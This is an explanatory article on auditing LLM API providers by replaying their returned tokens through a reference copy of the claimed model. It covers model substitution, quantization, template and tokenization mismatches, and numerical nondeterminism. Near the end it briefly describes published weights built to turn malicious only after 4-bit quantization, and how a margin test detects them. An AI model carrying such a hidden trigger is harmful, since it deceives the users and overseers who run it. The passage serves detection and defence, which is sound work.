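# Checking which language model an API served by replaying its tokens through a reference model

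## What the verifier is trying to find out

A large language model is a program that continues text. Most people who use one do not run it themselves but pay a company for access through an application programming interface (API). The customer's software sends a prompt and the name of a model, and the company's servers send back text. Some developers publish their models' weights, the billions of learned numbers that determine what a model writes. Anyone with enough hardware can run such an open-weight model, so a dozen companies may sell access to the same one and compete on price and speed. The customer sees only the text, which does not prove which model wrote it.

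One way to check which model an API served is to replay the text. A verifier who has the claimed model's weights runs the reply through a trusted copy of that model, called the reference model, and checks at each position whether the model, run as claimed, would have produced the returned token. The provider is the company that runs the model behind the API and says which model it is. The verifier may be a customer, an outside auditor, or the provider itself checking its own servers for faults.

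*Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai, Shi and colleagues, 2025) lists what a customer might receive instead of the named model: a smaller model from the same family, a copy stored in fewer bits, a model from another family, or a fine-tuned variant. The motive is usually cost, since large models need more hardware, and more expensive hardware. Some swaps happen for other reasons, such as a busy server passing requests to a less busy one. A provider can also load the right weights and still serve them badly.

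### Faulty deployments and false claims

Moonshot AI, the Chinese company behind the open-weight Kimi K2 models, found that other companies' versions of K2 behaved differently from its own, especially in tool calls. In a tool call, the model requests an action from other software, such as a web search, instead of answering. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025), the main paper on replay, cites vendors whose tool calls reached only 61–72% similarity to the reference.

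Moonshot AI's *K2 Vendor Verifier* sends 4,000 requests to each vendor and computes an F1 score, which combines the share of the vendor's tool calls that the official API also made with the share of the official API's tool calls that the vendor reproduced. Vendors' scores should be compared with the official API's score against itself, which is below 100% because its outputs are partly random. In the results of 15 November 2025, that score averaged 76% for one K2 model and 84% for another. A vendor at 72% on the first model is therefore only slightly below the official API's average. Nebius scored 50.6% on the second model and made 644 tool calls where the official API made 1,274, a difference that chance does not explain.

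None of this shows that anybody lied. vLLM's *Chasing 100% Accuracy* describes an engineer's attempt to match the official results with vLLM, which is open-source serving software, and reports that the out-of-the-box deployment was broken. Moonshot AI later wrote in *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"* that misused sampling settings accounted for a significant portion of the odd benchmark scores users had sent in.

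A company can also serve its own model incorrectly. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* describes three overlapping faults in the servers behind its Claude models in August and September 2025. One was in the code that selects tokens, where a shortcut for finding the most probable candidates sometimes returned wrong results and dropped the most probable one altogether, but only for certain batch sizes and model configurations. Anthropic deployed the change that led to this fault in late August. It rolled the change back for one model on 4 September, and for another on 12 September after noticing user complaints that matched the bug. A separate fault in the same weeks put stray Thai or Chinese characters into English answers.

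Anthropic's benchmarks had missed the problem, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake, and privacy rules limited which conversations engineers could read. A replay checks much closer to where this fault was than a benchmark that grades whole answers, because it compares individual tokens with what the weights imply. Karvonen and colleagues, one of whom works at Anthropic, propose the method for both providers and their customers.

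Some sellers may not be serving the named model at all. *Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) studied "shadow APIs", resellers that offer indirect access to models such as GPT-5, often in countries where the developer does not sell. The researchers found 17 such services in use across 187 academic papers and tested 24 endpoints (one model at one service) at three of the services. Their tool sends a fixed set of queries and matches the replies against a database of known models. Eleven of the 24 endpoints failed. On test endpoints whose true model the researchers knew, the tool wrongly reported a substitution 3% of the time and missed one 5% of the time, so its errors alone would produce far fewer than eleven failures.

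The tool's names for the substitutes are less trustworthy. It matched two supposed GPT-5 endpoints to GLM-4-9B, a small open model, yet those endpoints scored only 2 to 8 percentage points below the official GPT-5 on a competition mathematics test. Zhang and colleagues point out that a nine-billion-parameter model should have scored much lower. It is safer to conclude only that the endpoints do not behave like the official GPT-5.

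Other measurements from 2026 also show that the problem is real but varies between services. Lin, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Consistency and Transparency Analysis on Large Language Model API Gateways*, trained classifiers on official outputs and applied them to ten gateways, services that resell many companies' models through one interface. The classifier recognised 13% of the "GPT-5" replies as GPT-5 at one gateway and 97% at another, the same share as for the official API. Wu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *What the Middleman Delivers*, compared 20 resellers of GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5 with the official services on factual questions. They flagged seven of the ten resellers that charged less than the official price and two of the ten that did not. With so few services, this difference could be due to chance (p = 0.07). When they repeated the test 11 to 18 days later,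 7 of 35 service–model pairs gained or lost a flag.

A verifier can't reliably identify a model by asking it what it is. Cai and colleagues put identity questions to several open models and to 8-bit copies of them, 500 times each. At best, the replies named the model's family and developer. Direct questions about size or precision got reliable answers less than 5% of the time, and a hidden instruction to pose as Llama usually changed the name the model gave.

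### How a model picks the next token

A model reads and writes tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step it computes a logit, a raw score, for every token in its vocabulary. The softmax function turns these scores into probabilities that sum to one:

p_i = exp(ℓ_i / T) / Σ_j exp(ℓ_j / T)

Here ℓ_i is the logit of token i, and T is the temperature, which the customer or the provider chooses. The lower the temperature, the more probability goes to the token with the highest logit. At temperature zero the formula no longer applies, and the software takes the token with the highest logit, which is called greedy decoding.

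Two further settings trim the list of candidates before the draw. Top-k keeps the k highest-scoring tokens. Top-p keeps the smallest group of leading tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p; Anthropic gives 0.99 or 0.999 as its typical values. Suppose that only three tokens could follow "The cat sat on the":

| Token | Logit | Probability at T = 1 | At T = 0.5 | At T = 1 with k = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
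| mat | 5 | 0.705 | 0.879 | 0.731 |
| floor | 4 | 0.260 | 0.119 | 0.269 |
| roof | 2 | 0.035 | 0.002 | 0 |

A top-p of 0.95 would also remove "roof", because the first two tokens already have a combined probability of 0.965. If a provider promised T = 1 but ran the model at T = 0.5, the output would still be "mat" most of the time, and no single sentence would reveal the difference. Over thousands of tokens, though, unlikely words would appear less often than they should at T = 1.

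The draw uses a pseudo-random generator, which produces a fixed sequence of numbers from a starting number called the sampling seed. The same logits, settings, sampling code and seed therefore always produce the same token.

A language model generates an answer one token at a time, in a phase called decode, but it can process a whole prompt at once, in a phase called prefill. A verifier already has the finished answer, so it can append the answer to the prompt and process both in prefill. Karvonen and colleagues put the throughput of prefill at three to five times that of decode, so checking an answer takes much less computing time than generating it.

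Quantization, which stores numbers with fewer bits, is the easiest way to cheat without changing models. Providers commonly run models with 16 bits per weight, so a model with 70 billion weights takes up 140 gigabytes. At 4 bits per weight it takes up 35 and fits on far fewer processors. A provider can also quantize the key-value cache, which stores intermediate results so the model need not reprocess earlier text. Either step rounds numbers and so changes the logits slightly. If the logit for "mat" falls from 5 to 4.9 and the logit for "floor" rises from 4 to 4.1, the probability of "mat" falls from 0.705 to 0.665. "Mat" is still the most likely token, so the text will usually come out the same. Rounding changes the text mainly where two tokens were almost tied.

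Honest runs of the same model can produce slightly different numbers, because computer arithmetic rounds and the result depends on the order in which a processor adds numbers. A verifier therefore cannot require identical text. It has to test statistically whether the differences are larger than those between honest runs.

### The two hypotheses

Karvonen and colleagues start from a specification, written φ, which covers everything the provider claims about a run: the weights, the numerical precision, the sampling settings and the seed. The prompt template, the fixed wrapping that the server puts around a customer's words, belongs there too. The test then weighs two hypotheses:

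- H0: the provider followed φ, and only benign noise separates the returned tokens from those the verifier computes.
- H1: the provider departed from φ in some way, for instance with other weights, a lower precision or a different temperature.

The verifier gives each returned token a score for how badly it disagrees with the reference model, combines the scores over a batch into one number S, and flags the batch if S exceeds a threshold τ. To set τ, it scores runs it knows to be correct, called the honest baseline.

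H0 depends heavily on what counts as "benign noise". Cai and colleagues require the provider's distribution over outputs to be identical to the specified model's for every prompt. If read literally, an honest provider with a different brand of chip would violate this requirement. *API-TAIL* (TokenRhythm Technologies, 2026) loosens H0 to allow for differences in configuration, because honest sellers choose temperatures, repetition penalties and default instructions without documenting them. Its null hypothesis holds if any configuration from a list of legitimate ones could have produced the text. Each configuration added to the list protects some honest provider but also makes a dishonest one slightly harder to detect. The verifier therefore has to choose the list by judging what the customer is owed, which data can't settle.

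Rejecting H0 says that something departed from φ. It does not say what, or why.

### Error rates, with small numbers

At a given threshold, a test's false-alarm rate is the share of honest batches it flags, and its power is the share of deviating batches it flags. Suppose five honest batches score 1, 2, 3, 4 and 7, and five batches from a quantized copy score 5, 6, 8, 9 and 10. A threshold of 4.5 flags all five quantized batches and one honest batch, so power is 100% and the false-alarm rate is 20%. Raising the threshold to 7.5 eliminates the false alarms but lowers power to 60%.

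The AUC (area under the curve) describes the scores without fixing a threshold. It is the chance that a randomly chosen deviating batch scores higher than a randomly chosen honest one. The example has 25 such pairs, and the deviating batch scores higher in all but two, where it scores 5 or 6 and the honest batch scores 7. The AUC is therefore 23/25, or 0.92. Guessing would give 0.5, and perfect separation would give 1.

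A test with a high AUC can still be unusable if most providers are honest. If 10 of 1,000 providers cheat, a test with 90% power and a 1% false-alarm rate would catch 9 cheats and accuse about 10 honest providers. At a false-alarm rate of 10%, the most that TokenRhythm Technologies tolerates for any honest endpoint, it would accuse 99 honest providers. Karvonen and colleagues therefore measure AUC only where the false-alarm rate is below 1%, which makes their figures stricter than ordinary AUC figures.

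### Same model, same precision, same sampler

The verifier is checking whether the API served the claimed model, not whether its answers are good. Many AI evaluations use a second model to read and grade an answer, but in replay the second model is a copy of the claimed one, and the verifier uses only its logits. An answer passes if the claimed model would have given it, even if it is wrong or clumsy, and a better answer fails if another model wrote it. For example, at two of the services that Zhang and colleagues tested, the endpoint sold as Gemini 2.0 Flash matched the newer Gemini 2.5 Flash, so the label was false even though the customer may have gained by the swap.

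A departure from φ can lie in the model, its precision or the sampler, and some departures are much easier to detect than others. According to Cai and colleagues, text classifiers in earlier work could tell different models apart by their writing about 98% of the time, and larger models from smaller ones in the same series about 80% of the time. When they trained such classifiers to separate four models from their own 8-bit copies, accuracy stayed near 50%, about what guessing would achieve, so a verifier who cares about precision has to look at the logits.

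Whether the precision is "the same" also depends on what the provider promised. TokenRhythm Technologies counted endpoints as clearly honest if they advertised 16-bit or 8-bit weights or stated no precision, and set aside those with 4-bit weights. A provider that openly offers an 8-bit model at a lower price has kept its promise, so the verifier should run an 8-bit reference.

The sampler can fail while the other two work correctly, as happened in Anthropic's token-selection fault. Moonshot AI addressed its part of the problem on its own API by enforcing a temperature of 1.0 and a top-p of 0.95 in the model's thinking mode.

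The size of a discrepancy does not reliably show whether it comes from a different model or from rounding. In *Model Equality Testing*, Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024) audited 31 commercial endpoints for four Llama models by comparing sets of sampled replies instead of replaying them. They found that some implementations differed more from the published weights than an entirely different model would have. A verifier who wants to identify the cause of a discrepancy has to hold the other possible causes fixed, for example by requesting greedy decoding, which removes the effects of temperature and seed.

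### Who can run the test

All of these checks require the model's weights. Customers and auditors can run them on open-weight models such as Llama, Qwen or Kimi K2, but Karvonen and colleagues say that outsiders cannot use their methods to check a provider that serves a closed-weight model. For example, only Anthropic, or someone it trusts with the weights, can replay tokens through Claude.

The customers with the best-documented reason for suspicion mostly cannot run a replay, because most of the documented false claims concern closed models. Of the 24 endpoints that Zhang and colleagues tested, 18 were sold as GPT or Gemini, and Wu and colleagues looked only at closed models.

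They can compare a reseller's API with the developer's own. In *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?*, Miao, Huang and colleagues (2026) ask both endpoints the same simple multiple-choice questions many times and test whether the answers have the same distribution. An audit takes 250 requests to the reseller and costs less than five US cents on the models they priced. The method treats the official API as correct, so it cannot detect faults in that API. For some models, a minor change of settings also made a reseller fail the test even though it was serving the right model.

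## Replaying returned tokens through a reference copy

A customer can already test an API that serves an open-weight model without the provider's help. The customer requests replies at temperature zero, replays them through the reference model and checks whether each token has the highest logit. The customer and provider do not have to share a sampling seed, as Karvonen and colleagues point out, because greedy decoding does not use one. Most of the difficulty lies in reconstructing the exact text the provider's model received, since a small mistake in that text can make the same model look like a different one.

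### From the reply back to the logits

Before a server passes a customer's message to the model, it wraps the message in the prompt template, also called a chat template, whose markers separate the messages and label who wrote each one. Meta's *Llama 3.1* documents the template for that family of models with an example question about the capital of France. The input opens with a start marker and a header for the system role. The system message comes next and contains a knowledge cutoff of December 2023, a current date of 23 July 2024 and a sentence telling the model that it is a helpful assistant. It is followed by an end-of-turn marker, a header for the user, the question, another end-of-turn marker and a header for the assistant. The model starts writing after that last header.

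The verifier has to rebuild all of this, including the parts the customer never wrote. It then runs the rebuilt input and the returned reply through the model's tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens, and joins the two sequences. If the reply ended on its own rather than at a length limit, the model's last token was an end-of-turn marker. APIs normally omit this marker from the text, but the verifier can put it back and check it too.

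The verifier runs the joined sequence through the reference model in a single forward pass, without generating any tokens. At each position, the pass produces a row of logits that scores the candidates for the next token. If the prompt has 40 tokens and the reply has 3, the row at position 40 predicts the first reply token, and the rows at 41 and 42 predict the other two. The verifier ignores the rows before position 40 because they predict the prompt, which the provider's model did not generate. If the verifier's code is off by one position, it compares every reply token with the wrong prediction, and every provider appears to have served the wrong model.

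One pass is enough because the calculation at each position uses only that token and the tokens before it. Row 41 is therefore the same, apart from rounding, as the row the model would have computed when generating the text one token at a time.

The verifier does not even need a graphics processor. *token-difr*, an open-source package for the greedy test, sends the joined sequence to Fireworks, a hosting company whose API returns log-probabilities for the tokens in a prompt as well as for those it generates. These work as well as logits for comparing two tokens at the same position. At temperature 1,

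log p_i = ℓ_i − log Σ_j exp(ℓ_j)

and the last term is the same for every candidate, so it cancels when the verifier subtracts one log-probability from another. According to the package's documentation, an audit with 100 prompts and 200 tokens per reply typically costs less than two US cents.

This convenience requires trusting Fireworks to run the right model. The documentation suggests also testing Fireworks against the developer's own API, where there is one, or against replies saved from a local copy. A remote reference must also stay the same between audits. *Causal Judge Evaluation* (2025), which scores given texts token by token to evaluate AI systems, requires a fixed model snapshot and hashes (short fingerprints that change whenever a file changes) for the template and the tokenizer. It rejects "moving aliases", which are model names that a company can point at a new version. It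 also checks that the log-probabilities of the prompt and the reply add up to that of the two together, which can reveal that the boundary between them has shifted.

### Why the reference follows the provider's tokens

A verifier cannot reliably check the model by having the reference write its own answer and comparing the two texts, because the texts can diverge wherever two tokens are almost equally likely. Suppose the provider's reply begins "The capital of France is Paris" and the reference, at such a near tie, begins with "Paris" instead of "The". The texts then differ at almost every position, although both are correct and may come from identical weights.

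Guo, Qu and colleagues (2026) explain why small errors have such large effects in *IMMACULATE*, a framework for auditing API providers. Most of a model's computation is continuous, so a tiny error in the input produces a tiny error in the output. But choosing a token is a discrete step, so at a near tie a tiny error can change which token the model picks, and the model then builds the rest of its answer on that different token. To prevent this, they force the reference to make the same choices as the provider's model.

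Replay does this by supplying the provider's tokens to the reference. In the example, the reference gives "Paris" a slightly higher logit than "The" at the first position, and the verifier records a small disagreement. At the second position, the reference predicts what comes after "The", as the provider's model did, and the two agree again, so the near tie affects only one comparison.

The reference model can be run on any text, including text from another model, so the verifier has to measure how far each supplied token was from the reference's own choice at that position. In Guo and colleagues' method, the provider records its logits, which are compared with the reference's. A customer who receives only text has to compare the reference's logits with the returned tokens instead.

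A mixture-of-experts model contains many smaller networks, called experts, and sends each token through a few of them. Rounding can change which experts are used. Guo and colleagues force the replay to use the same experts as well as the same tokens, but a customer can't tell from the returned text which experts were used. A customer's replay of such a model can therefore differ more from the original run, even when the provider is honest.

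### Why checking is cheaper than generating

*Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, 2025) puts prefill throughput at three to ten times that of decode, a wider range than Karvonen and colleagues' three to five. The two phases do much the same arithmetic, but decode spends far more time moving data.

A model with eight billion weights takes up 16 gigabytes at 16 bits per weight. To generate 500 tokens for a single customer, a processor has to read those 16 gigabytes from memory about 500 times, because it must choose each token before it can start on the next. In a replay, all 500 tokens are already known, so the processor can read the weights once and use them for every position in parallel.

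In practice the gap is much smaller than 500 to 1, because servers generate text for many customers at once and each reading of the weights serves all of them. But each conversation has its own key-value cache, which the server has to load again at every step. Rinberg and colleagues say this repeated loading is why generation is slow.

Karvonen and colleagues recommend that a verifier replay only a random sample of a provider's output, because a wrong configuration affects all of the output in the same way.

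### The margin under greedy decoding

The margin measures how far the returned token's logit falls short of the highest one:

margin = (highest reference logit) − (reference logit of the returned token)

Suppose that at one position the reference gives token A a logit of 12.40, token B 12.35, token C 9.10, and every other token far less. The margin is zero if the provider returned A and 0.05 if it returned B. Noise could explain a margin of 0.05, since an error of just over 0.025 in each logit, in opposite directions, would put B ahead.

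If the provider returned C, the margin is 3.30. At temperature 1 the reference would give A a probability of 50%, B 48% and C 2%, so the provider's computation must have put C ahead of A despite odds of 27 to 1 in A's favor. Rounding noise can't plausibly explain that, so there must have been a difference in the weights, the precision, the sampler, or the text before this token. An honest provider can produce a margin of 3.30 if the verifier has rebuilt the prompt incorrectly.

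Karvonen and colleagues cap each margin at a maximum value before averaging over a batch, so that a few extreme tokens do not dominate the average. The main result that *token-difr* reports is the match rate, which is the share of tokens with a margin of zero. The match rate is simpler than the mean margin but treats all mismatches alike. A provider that returned B three times in 100 tokens, and the top token otherwise, would have a match rate of 97% and a mean margin of 0.0015. If it returned C instead of B, the match rate would still be 97%, but the mean margin would be 0.099, or 66 times as high.

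The greedy test covers only replies at temperature zero, and a dishonest provider could behave well only there.

### Five public Llama deployments

In November 2025, Karvonen and colleagues tried the greedy test on five companies that sold access to Llama 3.1 8B, one of Meta's smaller open-weight models. To learn what scores to expect, they first ran four configurations of the model themselves with the vLLM software: the ordinary 16-bit version, one quantized to 8 bits, one with only its key-value cache quantized to 8 bits, and one quantized to 4 bits. Each answered 2,000 prompts greedily, with up to 500 tokens per answer. They then replayed all the answers through the 16-bit model and used each configuration's mean margin as a reference band.

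They then sent the same prompts to the five providers, with the same length limit, and replayed the replies in the same way. This gave about 500,000 tokens per provider, with an average of 250 per reply.

| Provider | Mean margin | Karvonen and colleagues' interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| Groq | Between the 16-bit band and the 8-bit-cache band | Consistent with the near-16-bit configuration it advertised |
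| Silicon Flow | Near the 8-bit band | Consistent with the 8-bit configuration it advertised |
| Hyperbolic | Higher than these two | No specific cause given |
| Cerebras | Higher than these two | An older chat template probably explains much of it |
| DeepInfra | Higher than these two | An older chat template probably explains much of it |

Groq's result is the most informative because a low margin over half a million tokens is hard to get with the wrong weights, a coarse quantization or a different prompt. It is evidence against all three, at least for greedy requests.

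The researchers inspected output from Cerebras and DeepInfra by hand and found that both providers used an earlier version of the Llama template with an older system prompt. They think this accounts for a substantial part of the divergence, but they did not try to separate it from other causes. A verifier could do so by replaying the same replies with the older template. If the template were the whole explanation, the margins should fall to one of the four bands.

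Providers can easily end up with different templates. On Hugging Face, where developers publish model files, the user yuchenlin reported in *new tokenizer contains the cutoff date and today date by default* that an update to the Llama template had added a default system message with the knowledge cutoff and the date. Another user complained that the implicit prefix was causing "massive headaches". A provider that had copied the files before the update would have kept sending the model the old input. It is unknown whether this happened at Cerebras or DeepInfra.

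The date can make the prompts differ even when both sides have the new template. A copy of the template in SambaNova's *Chat templates* fills in 26 July 2024 if the server supplies no date, but a server that supplies the real date sends a slightly different prompt each day. To replay replies from such a server, a verifier has to use the date of each original reply.

A few words at the start of the prompt can matter this much because they remain part of the context for every later token. The documentation of *token-difr* gives rough figures for how far various differences lower the match rate:

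| Difference from the reference | Typical drop in match rate |
|---|---|
| 8-bit instead of 16-bit | 1–3% |
| Different tokenization format | 1–5% |
| Different system prompt | 5–20% |
| Different model | 20% or more |

These are rules of thumb with no published experiment behind them. If they are roughly right, the wrong system prompt can completely hide the effect of 8-bit quantization, so a verifier should confirm the template before drawing conclusions about precision. The documentation sets no universal passing score. It recommends testing several providers of the same model and investigating any that scores noticeably lower, such as 94% when the others score 98%.

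### A different specification is not always a worse model

Karvonen and colleagues present the high scores as evidence of a different specification, not as a measure of the model's quality. A deployment with last year's system prompt might answer just as well and would still get a high score. The score could also be high because the verifier used the wrong template.

The choice of reference can also cause an honest provider to be wrongly flagged. *Detecting 4-Bit Adversaries at the Token Level* examines an attack in which published weights behave normally at full precision but turn malicious after quantization. The margin test wrongly flagged even the honest 4-bit deployments when the reference was at full precision. When each 4-bit model was compared with a baseline at the same precision, the test produced no false alarms and still flagged every malicious version tried. The experiment covered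 only three small models and two 4-bit formats, so it is limited evidence about large models. The cause of the false alarms is general, though, because a score measured against a full-precision reference includes the effects of both quantization and any tampering.

### Recovering the tokens from the text

Most APIs return text rather than tokens, and different token sequences can produce the same text. vLLM's *No More Retokenization Drift* gives the example of a model that generates "HAVING" as "H" and "AVING". The tokenizer may then split the finished word into "HAV" and "ING". The verifier would look up the reference's logit for "HAV", a token the provider's model never chose, and might record a large margin even if the provider served the right model.

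Joining two texts before encoding them can cause a similar problem. *TokTier* (2026) reports that the Llama 3.1 8B tokenizer encodes "pipeline" as one token, but gives two tokens when "pipe" and "line" are encoded separately, which shifts every later position. The verifier should encode the prompt and the reply separately, because the prompt's tokens were already fixed when the provider's model began generating the reply.

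It is less clear how much this matters. In *How Far Does Lossless Re-tokenization Move an RLVR Update?*, Dong and Qin (2026) sampled 2,048 replies in each of twelve combinations of model and task, converted them to text and encoded them again. The tasks were addition and school mathematics problems. For Llama 3.1 8B, between 0.05% and 0.34% of replies came back with different tokens. The highest rate was 5.2%, for a very small Qwen model, whose affected replies differed by only 2.6 tokens on average. At most 0.08% of all tokens differed in any combination. Usually, the model had generated text as smaller tokens that the tokenizer merged when encoding it again.

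The *token-difr* documentation gives a much higher figure, a drop of 1–3% in the match rate. Match rates are generally above 95% when the package works from text, and often above 98% when providers return the tokens themselves. Part of the difference between the two sources may come from the prompts. The package uses WildChat, a collection of real conversations, and the replies probably contain more unusual text than answers to arithmetic problems. A wrong split can also disturb the prediction of the tokens just after it. Neither source tests these explanations.

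At Dong and Qin's rate, a verifier could almost ignore the problem, but at the package's rate it is as large as the effect of 8-bit quantization. A verifier can avoid choosing between the two figures by passing the honest baseline through the same conversion, which means generating replies with the reference model, turning them into text and encoding them again before replaying them. The baseline then contains the same kind of error as the provider's replies.

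A better solution is for the provider to return the tokens. Since version 0.10.2, the vLLM software has had an option that adds two lists to each reply: the prompt tokens after the server has applied the template, and the tokens the model generated. With both lists, the verifier no longer has to guess the template or how the text was split into tokens. But the provider has to make the option available, and the verifier should still convert the tokens back to text to confirm that they match the reply.

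Tool calls, where Moonshot AI saw its vendors diverge, are harder to recover than ordinary text. The server parses a call into a structured object before returning it, and the vLLM project warns that turning the object back into text can change spaces and formatting. The parser may even correct invalid code, which hides the model's mistake from the verifier. Dong and Qin converted nine parsed tool calls back into text, and none matched the original text. A verifier who wants to replay tool calls should therefore try to get the raw tokens.

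Long conversations carry some of the same risk, because the server applies the template again to the earlier messages. In Dong and Qin's tests, reapplying it left the text unchanged in only two of six constructed cases. An audit that uses single questions avoids the problem.

### Text that the customer never sees

Many recent models write out a long chain of reasoning before they answer, and some APIs hide it. Guo and colleagues note that companies such as OpenAI bill customers for these hidden tokens. The final answer depends on the reasoning just as it depends on the prompt. For example, the result of a calculation may be almost certain after two pages of working. If the verifier replays only the question and the result, the reference has to predict the number without the working. It may then give several other numbers higher logits, which would give an honest provider a high margin.

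A verifier can replay a reasoning model's output only if the API returns the complete reasoning text or the customer can switch the reasoning off. A summary is not enough, because the model's answer was conditioned on the original text.

Providers can also add their own instructions or insert material such as search results. A customer who has only the text can't tell whether a high margin comes from a different model or from an instruction the provider added. *FlashProve-Next* (2026) aims at a different kind of check, in which the provider supplies a proof that covers hidden prompts, injected content and hidden reasoning as well as the visible reply, without revealing the model's weights.

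## Why an honest provider's tokens do not always match

Even if the verifier has the right weights and the exact prompt and tokens, some of an honest provider's tokens will usually differ from the reference model's choices because the two computers round numbers differently. The verifier needs to know how large these differences are between honest runs before it can interpret the provider's margins.

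### Adding the same numbers in a different order

Computers store most numbers to a limited number of significant digits and round off the rest. Suppose a computer keeps three digits and has to add 1,230, 4 and 4, whose exact sum is 1,238. Adding from left to right, it first gets 1,234, which it rounds to 1,230. Adding the other 4 gives 1,230 again. If it adds the two 4s first, it gets 8, and then 1,238, which it rounds to 1,240.

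Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* describes the same effect on a real computer, where adding the same eight numbers in 10,000 random orders produced 102 different sums. The order matters a great deal for language models because every layer adds up thousands of products and passes the rounded results to the next.

A graphics processor (GPU) computes these sums with kernels, small programs that divide the work among its many cores. The results of the kernels that models use to generate text rarely depend on which core finishes first. When Thinking Machines Lab repeated one matrix multiplication 1,000 times on the same data, it got exactly the same result every time. This is evidence against the common explanation that outputs vary because the cores finish in an unpredictable order and add in their results as they do.

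The order of addition changes mainly because servers process many customers' requests in batches. If the batch is large, each core can add up all the numbers for one request from beginning to end. If the batch is small, this would leave most cores idle, so the kernel splits each sum among several cores and then adds the partial results. The batch size depends on how busy the server is, which a customer cannot see or control. The same prompt can therefore get slightly different logits at different times, even if the provider has changed nothing.

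Other differences between honest providers have the same effect. Different types of GPU and different software versions use different kernels. A provider may also run a large model on several GPUs using tensor parallelism, in which each GPU computes part of a sum. The order in which the parts are added can depend on the number of GPUs.

Replay can also add numbers in a different order from generation. When a provider generates the 1,000th token, the results for the earlier tokens are already in the key-value cache, whereas a verifier computes everything in a single pass. Some kernels add up cached and new values separately, so even a provider that replays its own output on the same machine may not get exactly the same logits.

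### From a small change to a different token

Like the rounding in quantization, this noise changes a greedy answer only where two tokens nearly tie. Thinking Machines Lab sent the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times to a Qwen3 model with 235 billion weights, using greedy decoding and generating 1,000 tokens each time, and got 80 different answers. All 1,000 runs began with the same 102 tokens. At the 103rd token, 992 runs said Feynman was born in "Queens, New York" and the other 8 said "New York City". The most common complete answer came up 78 times, so a verifier who insisted on that exact text would have rejected 92% of these honest runs.

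In *LLM-42*, Gond, Kamath and colleagues (2026) found a similar pattern with Llama 3.1 8B. They generated answers to 350 prompts one at a time, then again on a server that received six requests per second. The two answers to a prompt typically matched for hundreds of tokens before the first difference, but after it they rarely matched for even a few tokens in a row. In a replay, though, a flip like the one between "Queens" and "New York City" adds only one small margin.

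Mixture-of-experts models have a second kind of near tie, inside the network. For each token, a router scores the experts and selects the few with the highest scores. If rounding changes which experts are selected, a different expert processes the token, and the logits can change by much more than a rounding error. Some servers also limit how many tokens an expert can process from one batch. Karvonen and colleagues point out that a token's experts can then depend on which other requests are in the batch.

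### The same weights in different software

Providers also choose different inference engines, the programs that load a model and generate text with it. Pape, Evertz and Schönherr (2026), in *The Silent Hyperparameter*, compared five engines with Hugging Face's transformers library. They used the same 16-bit weights, prompts and type of GPU, with greedy decoding, and ran one request at a time so that batch size could not cause differences.

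The largest gap was 16.6 percentage points. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, a 7-billion-weight reasoning model from DeepSeek scored as follows:

| Engine | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| transformers | 78.5% |
| vLLM | 78.3% |
| llama.cpp | 78.2% |
| SGLang | 78.2% |
| LMDeploy | 73.5% |
| Ollama | 61.9% |

Rounding explains little of this gap. Ollama and LMDeploy added an extra start marker to a prompt that already had one. Removing it brought LMDeploy up to 78.2%. By default, Ollama also applied a repetition penalty, which lowers the scores of tokens that have already appeared. Switching it off raised Ollama's result by 11.7 points. In a replay, the extra marker would count as a wrong prompt and the penalty as a wrong sampler. Either could produce large margins even with the right weights, and the operator may not know about either setting.

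Smaller differences remained after Pape and colleagues corrected the defaults. One cause was prefix caching, which reuses stored results when prompts begin with the same text. It makes the engine process a prompt in pieces, which changes the order in which it adds numbers. With prefix caching off, the DeepSeek model answered seven more of 198 difficult science questions correctly in Ollama and one fewer in llama.cpp. No single numerical optimization consistently helped or harmed the scores, so these differences look like noise rather than a loss of quality.

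They also measured the noise directly, by comparing each engine with the transformers library on the text before their outputs diverged. For most engines, the log-probability of the top token typically differed by less than 0.01, where 0.01 is a change of about 1% in the token's probability. Reasoning models had larger errors. The researchers looked for a faulty layer to explain the differences but found that small errors built up gradually throughout the network.

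The size of the effect also depends on the model. Masoudian, Elchafei and colleagues (2026) compared vLLM with the transformers library on three small models, using greedy decoding, in *What We Observe as LLM Behavior Can Be a Side-effect of Inference Backend*. Benchmark scores were practically the same for Llama and Gemma models with about a billion weights, but 10 of 11 measures differed significantly for a Qwen model with 1.5 billion weights. Masoudian and colleagues attribute this difference to vLLM's kernels, mainly because the weights and precision were the same. A verifier therefore can't measure the noise on one model and assume it will be the same for another.

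### Making a server repeatable

A server can remove the noise from batching by always adding numbers in the same order. Thinking Machines Lab wrote batch-invariant kernels that do this at any batch size. For example, to process 1,000 cached tokens, an ordinary kernel might use four parts of 250 to keep the cores busy at that moment. The batch-invariant version always uses parts of 256 tokens, which here gives three full parts and one of 232. With these kernels, all 1,000 answers about Feynman were identical.

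The fixed order is slower because the kernels can no longer adapt to the load. In a speed test on a smaller model, 1,000 requests took 26 seconds with ordinary vLLM and 55 seconds with the new kernels. An improved attention kernel reduced this to 42 seconds.

SGLang, another open-source engine, added a deterministic mode based on these kernels in September 2025. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* reports that the normal mode produced up to 18 different outputs in 50 trials, while the deterministic mode always produced one. The deterministic mode also works with several speed optimizations, and with random sampling if the request includes a seed. It made requests take 34% longer on average with two of the three attention kernels that LMSYS tested, and up to 55% longer with the third. At first, it did not support mixture-of-experts models, but the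 current documentation, SGLang's *deterministic inference*, includes an example with one. vLLM has a similar mode, and its *batch invariance* documentation lists support for GPUs from NVIDIA, AMD and Intel.

In these modes, one request that needs repeatable output slows down every request in the same batch. Gond and colleagues measured a server that generated a total of 931 tokens per second for 11 requests. When one of the 11 needed repeatable output, SGLang's deterministic mode reduced the total to 415. With their own system, LLM-42, the total was 911.

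LLM-42 does this by replaying tokens inside the server. It generates a few dozen tokens with the ordinary fast kernels, then replays them through the same model in a window of fixed size. Most kernels add numbers in the same order when their input is the same size, so the replay gives the same result every time. LLM-42 keeps the tokens up to the first disagreement, takes the next token from the replay, discards the rest and continues from there. If a request needs repeatable output, the customer receives only tokens that have passed this check. Other requests skip it.

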